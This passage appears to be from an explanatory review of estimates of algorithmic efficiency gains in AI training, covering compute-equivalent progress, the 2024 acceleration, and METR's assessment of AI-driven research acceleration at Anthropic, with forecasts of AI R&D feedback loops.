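The range of 1 to 50 comes mostly from uncertainty about $k$. If $k$ is small, adding compute raises ability only a little, so any improvement from other sources is equivalent to a lot of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low value of $k$. The central estimate of 6 depends on only twelve models from one company. When the researchers tracked the models with the highest $b$ at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

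### Catching up with an ability

After a developer reaches a new level of ability, others usually reach it with much less compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured this catch-up progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each level on the index, he found each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through these models.

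| Index level | Period covered | Record-setting models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 40 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February 2025 – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |

The median fall in required compute across all levels was 16-fold per year. The average weighted by Scher's confidence in each level was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. His own overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

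The highest rates clearly don't reflect real algorithmic progress. The series for level 45 starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but nobody made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week. The method also uses the lowest compute figure at each level, which favours models whose compute is underestimated. Critics suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which both used a lot of compute for their ability, were responsible for the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average was 44 and the median stayed at 16.

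The series for level 20 is the most informative because it covers more than two years, includes eight models, and starts with GPT-4, which Scher thinks was probably the first model to reach that level. The rate for this series is 8.6, which is well below the headline figure and close to the estimates by Ho, Denain and colleagues.

The table shows what each rate means for a developer who wants to match the ability of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier. The last column assumes that the original run cost $100 million and that the price of a FLOP hasn't changed.

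| Fall per year | Halving time | Fall over two years | Compute needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $11 million |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 36× | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | $2.8 million |
| 16× | 3 months | 256× | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP | $390,000 |
| 60× | 2 months | 3,600× | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | $28,000 |

If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, only a well-funded company could repeat the run after two years, while if it falls 60-fold a year, a small research group could. The rate also matters for forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more hardware. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs combined.

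Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's answers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) similarly finds that algorithmic progress matters most below the frontier, where it lets small, cheap models do what once took much larger ones. A developer's private techniques contribute about as much to this progress below the frontier as shared ones do.

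The compute that today's methods save is harder to measure at the frontier, because no one has trained a model as capable as today's best with the methods of several years ago. Doing so would take a vast amount of compute, so researchers train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

### Where the gains came from

The estimates so far don't show which innovations saved the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported.

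One experiment started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and reversed individual design choices, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes each token's position. Most of these choices had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older type of network, predicted a 21.7-fold total reduction, but the measured reduction was only 7.9-fold because the savings overlapped.

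Next, they tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained three types of model at many sizes, from about 1.6 to 29 million parameters: the modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. The LSTM is the type of network that Transformers replaced. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can relate each token directly to earlier ones. The fitted losses for the LSTM and the retro Transformer were

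$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{retro}} = 1.9 + 74.9\,C^{-0.089}$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{0.089/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.33}$. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as $C^{0.33}$, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The modern Transformer's exponent was 0.093, close to the retro Transformer's 0.089, so the improvements since 2017 save about the same fraction of compute at every scale.

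In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The other innovation that depends on scale is the Chinchilla law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and data only as $C^{0.27}$. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that both should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's rule therefore wastes more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste from the Chinchilla formula rather than by training models. They also had to assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then switched to Chinchilla's.

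The following breakdown of the gains is extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

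The last change includes a factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could account for the difference.

The total is very uncertain. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 10,000. Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more reliable, since it stayed the same when Gundlach and colleagues varied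 the exponents.

### The choice of reference model

If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the old model used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same methods but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate for notable models. The gain over an LSTM then rises by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays twofold. The table starts from an assumed 1,000-fold gain over the LSTM.

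| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 2 | 16.8 | 2,660× | 2× |

The comparison with the LSTM seems to show steady algorithmic progress during these two years, even though nobody invented anything in that time. The apparent progress comes from growth in the extra compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer. Historical estimates that start in 2012 include a large amount of this growth, so they are a poor guide to how quickly researchers are improving current methods.

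The figure of exactly zero progress in the last column depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models save a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, with the gain still growing in both. If the gain does grow with scale, the gain over an ordinary Transformer also rises, but again because compute grows.

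A developer whose compute budget stays the same benefits much less. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept increasing their compute, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at constant compute came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

Scale-dependent gains are also a problem for the estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues. They assumed that $k$, the effect of compute on capability, stays the same over time, and acknowledged that they didn't have enough data to test this.

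### Better data and borrowed answers

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to the one Ai2 used for OLMo 2. The earliest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contained pages that a trained classifier had picked out as useful from a much larger crawl of the web.

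Since the loss on different texts isn't comparable, Patel and Han compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But if the compute gains were independent, they would multiply to a factor of about 44, rather than 15. With the newest data, the newest recipe seems to have saved only about another 25% of compute. Multiplying the separate gains therefore overstates the total, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

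The yearly gain of 1.57 is far below 3, and the design of the experiment explains much of the difference. All the recipes were Transformers, and Patel and Han chose the best balance of parameters and data for each combination, so their comparison excludes both innovations that dominated Gundlach and colleagues' total. The runs were also too small to show gains that appear only at larger scales. Patel and Han argue that the newer recipes mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs stable, which a comparison of small runs can't show.

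Better data may matter less for frontier models, though. Small models benefit from careful data selection because they have little capacity, while large ones can also learn from lower-quality text. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that not filtering at all works best with enough compute.

Patel and Han also left out data that developers create for a purpose. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, which was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks test material like this synthetic data, so Qwen3 appears far more efficient. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that. The compute needed for a given benchmark score can therefore fall more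 than the compute needed for abilities in general.

Distillation also complicates these estimates, which usually include only the student's compute. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Leaving out the teacher's compute would make this a gain of more than 30 times. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, although developers often don't disclose which models they distilled. Scher included them because developers who are catching up do use existing models to train new ones. Both choices are reasonable for the question each estimate addresses, but omitting the teacher's compute makes catching up appear to take less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch.

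### Efficiency gains in reinforcement learning

Almost all of these estimates concern pretraining, because developers publish very little about the compute they use afterwards. Some estimates still include the effects of RL in the models' scores. Scher, for instance, used reasoning models' scores at their highest effort but generally counted only their pretraining compute. He thinks the omitted compute was under 10% of pretraining compute for most of the models he studied. But the reasoning models also used more compute for each answer, so some of the compute saved in training was used at inference instead. In his comparison of two Qwen models released about seven months apart, the newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers.

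A few estimates address how much pretraining compute RL and other later training can replace. Ho and Berg (2025) found that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from about ten times more pretraining. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year for all training after pretraining, without explaining how it reached that figure. Neither figure measures how quickly RL itself is becoming more efficient.

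For RL, work on this question in 2026 mostly compares individual methods, as Zhu and colleagues did with restarted rollouts. Researchers can't simply multiply these speed-ups into a yearly rate, because the gains may overlap, as they do in pretraining. Forethought found no study that measures the compute-equivalent gain of RL across different amounts of compute.

Another problem for such a study is that different RL recipes level off at different scores. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%. The compute-equivalent gain from longer rollouts therefore depends on the target score. It is below 1 for a low target and infinite for a target of 63%, which the standard run would never reach.

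Forethought thinks gains from RL probably also depend on scale, because weak models rarely succeed and so have little to learn from, but it calls the evidence suggestive at best. In the Epoch AI post, Ho's best guess for all training, including RL, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A wide interval is appropriate because the part of training that has changed most in recent years has the least public data.

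## How have efficiency gains made frontier models more capable?

When a given model takes less compute to train, a developer can use the original amount of compute to train a better one. Frontier models have improved both because developers used more compute and because they got more out of each FLOP. Researchers combine the two as effective compute, which is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date.

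Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year, the rate that Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives for frontier models since 2020. The previous section's central estimates of efficiency growth were about threefold a year based on loss and about sixfold based on benchmarks.

| Years since the reference date | Physical compute | Effective compute, efficiency growing 3× a year | Effective compute, efficiency growing 6× a year |
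|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 225 | 900 |

If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, a training run with 25 times as much compute as one two years earlier should produce a model that would have taken 225 to 900 times as much with the old methods. Compute and efficiency gains multiply, so their shares of the total are measured on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency accounts for 41% of the growth at the low end of that range and 53% at the high end. By this estimate, better methods and data have contributed about as much to frontier models as larger training runs have.

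Effective compute is always a calculated figure, and the calculation uses a single number for efficiency, even though some of the largest efficiency gains grew with the size of the training run.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI's scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. On Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 14 points a year. One Epoch AI analysis finds a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, and another finds about 15 since April 2024. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so older scores can shift by a few points.

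Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year on the original version of the scale, which has smaller units. This is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also compared capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A rise of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

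Growth in effective compute seems to explain this rise almost perfectly. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If effective compute grows 30 times a year, the predicted rise is

$$0.168 \times \ln(5 \times 6) = 0.57 \text{ units a year}$$

The match is partly circular, though, because Ho and colleagues derived the factor of 6 from the part of this same rise that compute didn't explain.

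The factor of 3 is a better test because it comes from the loss in predicting text. It implies a rise of 0.45 units, which leaves about a sixth of the actual rise unexplained. RL and longer reasoning could account for this gap, since neither lowers the pretraining loss. But all these numbers are uncertain enough that the gap may not exist.

Even a close match wouldn't prove that effective compute caused the rise. Spending on AI and available training data have also grown quickly, and any quantity that grows exponentially will correlate with a score that rises in a straight line. The straight line also depends on how researchers built the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

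### The acceleration of 2024

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by about 40% from October 2024. Ho and colleagues also found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on their own scale, a 1.95-fold increase.

In tests on artificial data with perfectly steady progress, the method for detecting accelerations wrongly found one 38% of the time on average. Epoch also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the estimate of the slower early rate depends partly on them.

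Better evidence comes from an April 2026 report by Epoch AI, which fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The three overlap, since the ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks, but noise alone is unlikely to have produced all three results.

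Epoch attributes the acceleration mainly to reasoning models. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the break, but the date of the break isn't precise enough to rule them out. A fit with two straight lines that meet at the break can't show a sudden jump, so the jump appears as a steeper line that starts earlier. With the slopes that Ho and colleagues found, a jump of only 0.14 units in September would move the break back to April. The difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and o1-mini in September was 0.35 units.

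Progress may also have sped up before the reasoning models. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scores 1.67, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than four months later, scores 1.81. That gain of 0.14 units is twice the gain over the whole year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Two models can't establish a trend, but something other than reasoning may have helped.

The strongest evidence that RL sped up progress is that reasoning models have improved faster than other models since September 2024. The best reasoning models raised the frontier by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning gained only 6. The frontier had already been rising by at least 6 points a year before 2024, so reasoning models account for the entire acceleration. But developers also moved their best researchers and data to reasoning models, so the other models would probably have improved faster if reasoning models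 had never been invented.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of longer inference, because reasoning models use both. The scores Ho and colleagues list for o1, o3 and GPT-5 were measured at high reasoning effort. Effective compute counts only training, so it leaves out whatever part of the rise came from longer answers. Ord's comparison of two Claude models, described earlier, suggests that this part was large at first.

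The effect of better data is hard to assess separately, because the tasks that models practise on in RL are also data, and developers publish no figures that would allow a comparison over time.

Total training compute apparently didn't start growing faster when AI progress sped up in 2024 and 2025, so it probably doesn't explain the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the trend, argues that developers achieved the faster progress without increasing compute costs any faster than before. RL compute grew much faster than the total, but from a very small base.

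That small base could make the acceleration temporary. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, suggests that developers were scaling up expensive new methods from a low starting level, which they can do only until those methods take up a large part of the budget. Even so, if the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, it ends up about ten times as long as it would have been, and that ratio remains after growth returns to the old rate.

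Popst also points out that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI systems gave researchers much help with coding, so AI research by AI systems did not cause it.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, aiming to improve on GPT-4o through much larger-scale pretraining. The model doesn't reason at length before answering. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

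The same formula gives the compute that GPT-4.5's methods would have needed to reach GPT-5's score:

$$e^{(2.65 - 2.09)/0.168} \approx 28 \text{ times as much}$$

The result ranges from 16 using the slope for Llama 2 models to about 106 using the slope for Llama 3.1. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so its full efficiency advantage is even larger. At the ordinary rate of sixfold a year, six months of progress would account for a factor of only about 2.4.

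Most of the difference comes from using GPT-4.5 as the reference. It was already behind o1 when it came out, since o1 had scored 2.28 two months earlier. Compared with o3, which scored 2.51 in April 2025, GPT-5 gained 0.14 units in four months. If both used the same training compute, that equals a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency, or about 12-fold a year, which is within the range estimated in the previous section.

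The pair does show that a developer can produce a much better model with less training compute by using that compute differently. If SemiAnalysis is right, GPT-5 used the same base model as GPT-4o, and OpenAI got the improvement from post-training. But a developer can switch compute from pretraining to RL only once. GPT-5's score also relied on long reasoning, which raises the cost of each answer.

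### How developers spend the savings

An efficiency gain makes a frontier model more capable only if the developer uses it for that purpose. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on a training run and finds a method that needs only a sixth of the compute.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the planned model | Costs $17 million |
| Spend the full $100 million on training | Adds 0.30 units of capability, about 6 to 7 months of frontier progress |
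| Train the planned model and use the rest for research | Leaves $83 million for experiments |

Cheaper models are the easiest of these to observe from outside. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. These are the costs of using models, so the decline also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and shorter answers. Epoch adds that the trend may partly reflect distilled models, which do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere.

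Frontier developers spend most of the savings from efficiency gains on better models and more research. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute. Researchers use experiments to find further savings, although the experiments don't improve the current model. A gain in efficiency can therefore lead to further gains, even if people do all the research.

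### AI systems that speed up research

AI systems now do part of that research. Anthropic has tested its models on making a piece of training code run faster. They sped it up by a factor of about 3 in May 2025 and 52 in April 2026.

The 52-fold speedup on this task doesn't mean that every developer's training code would become 52 times faster. The task has a clear goal and an automatic check, and its starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years optimising the code for frontier training runs. Researchers also have to choose ideas, design experiments, wait for results and interpret them.

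The effect on the whole depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $a$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/a}$$

The table applies the two results to different shares of the work, on the generous assumption that AI speeds up all of each share as much as it sped up the test code.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up at 3× | Total speed-up at 52× |
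|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15× | 1.24× |
| 50% | 1.5× | 1.96× |
| 90% | 2.5× | 8.5× |

If AI helps with half of the work, increasing its speedup on that half from 3 to 52 times raises the overall speedup from 1.5 to only 1.96 times. Further gains on the same half would add almost nothing, because the overall speedup can't exceed 2 times.

Researchers can partly get around this limit by changing how they work. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that 8 times as much code doesn't mean 8 times as much research. But if coding used to take half of everyone's time and every project still needed the same mix of work, even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. The eightfold increase suggests that staff now use code for things they used to do in other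 ways, or not at all.

Kwa calculates that each researcher's total output more than doubled, on standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. One person who replied to Kwa's note described the most likely weakness. Their team can test more product ideas than before, but finds good ones about as often. If the same is true in AI research, much of the extra code adds little.

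Anthropic divided the development of its models into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's part in each. The share of the work that Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Globaia's summary. None of the work was fully automated. These ratings don't measure how much time Claude saved.

The writer Ramez Naam, who disputes that an "intelligence explosion" is imminent, argued in September 2026 that progress on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. If he is right, faster coding had not yet led to better research at OpenAI. Measuring this directly requires data on how fast a developer's models improve, including unreleased ones.

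### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. That version's central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration.

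METR then studied the question inside Anthropic from August to October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, a benchmark index, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The estimated acceleration depends on which models and methods the analysis includes.

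| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's own figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's reservations: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to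 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff rated the effect of AI much higher, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these ratings little weight because staff answered quickly in informal polls, and because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress.

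Doubling the rate of progress on the index takes much more than doubling the rate of efficiency gains. Suppose physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and effective compute used to grow 15- to 30-fold a year. For capability to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow as much in one year as it used to in two.

| | Before | After the rate of progress doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute per year | 15–30× | 225–900× |
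| Growth in physical compute per year | 5× | 5× |
| Growth in efficiency per year | 3–6× | 45–180× |

Efficiency gains of 45 to 180 times a year are hard to believe. More likely, the old relation between compute and capability no longer holds. RL on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, or longer inference, could raise scores without making training as a whole that much more efficient.

Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it's "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up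 Anthropic's research. METR's researchers were also unsure how to interpret what they saw. Their estimate is better evidence than staff polls or a single coding task, but the public can't verify much of it.

Figures from OpenAI could provide a later check. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published data in late November on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and proposed this as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. A low loss is harder to fake than a high benchmark score, but loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, and pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from RL.

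### One-time jump or feedback loop

Forecasts of AI progress differ mainly over whether each gain in efficiency makes the next one come sooner. Better AI systems speed up research, but researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR presented a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research through such feedback loops.

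A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this balance. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it doubles about every 4.6 months. Suppose the first doubling takes that long, and each later one takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before.

| Time for each doubling | Efficiency gain after 12 months | After 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% longer than the last | 5× | 12× |
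| The same as the last | 6× | 28× |
| 20% shorter than the last | 10× | 17,000× |

If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, all the doublings together take only 23 months, however many there are. Efficiency can't become infinite, so something must slow the process before then, such as the time and hardware that experiments need. Still, a moderate change in one assumption can make the difference between steady progress and an explosion. The data can't yet show which to expect, because the predicted gains after a year range only from 5 to 10 times, and current estimates of efficiency gains are too imprecise to distinguish between them.

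The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its forecasts on how much effective compute an AI system would need to automate coding or research, and how quickly developers will reach that amount. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe one way to set the threshold for coding. They take the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract 1, and assume the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. A speed-up of 2 would then grow to 3, then 5, then 9.

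METR's report changed the group's forecasts within days. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

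The AI Futures Project reasoned that if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8). That speedup comes about five months earlier than in the group's *AI 2027* scenario.

The forecast depends on how AI's contribution grows. If progress continues at twice the old rate, 2027 will see about two years' worth. If each gain speeds up the next, the group's model predicts four to five years' worth. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme point out that METR's data fit a one-time jump just as well as a feedback loop. If one larger training run caused the jump and AI's real contribution is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027. METR's finding that compute didn't grow faster counts against that explanation, but the evidence for it isn't public.

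METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, compute or data, but it isn't confident in this because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the evidence of acceleration seriously but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He notes that small differences in how quickly an exponential process speeds up can greatly change when it reaches a given point.
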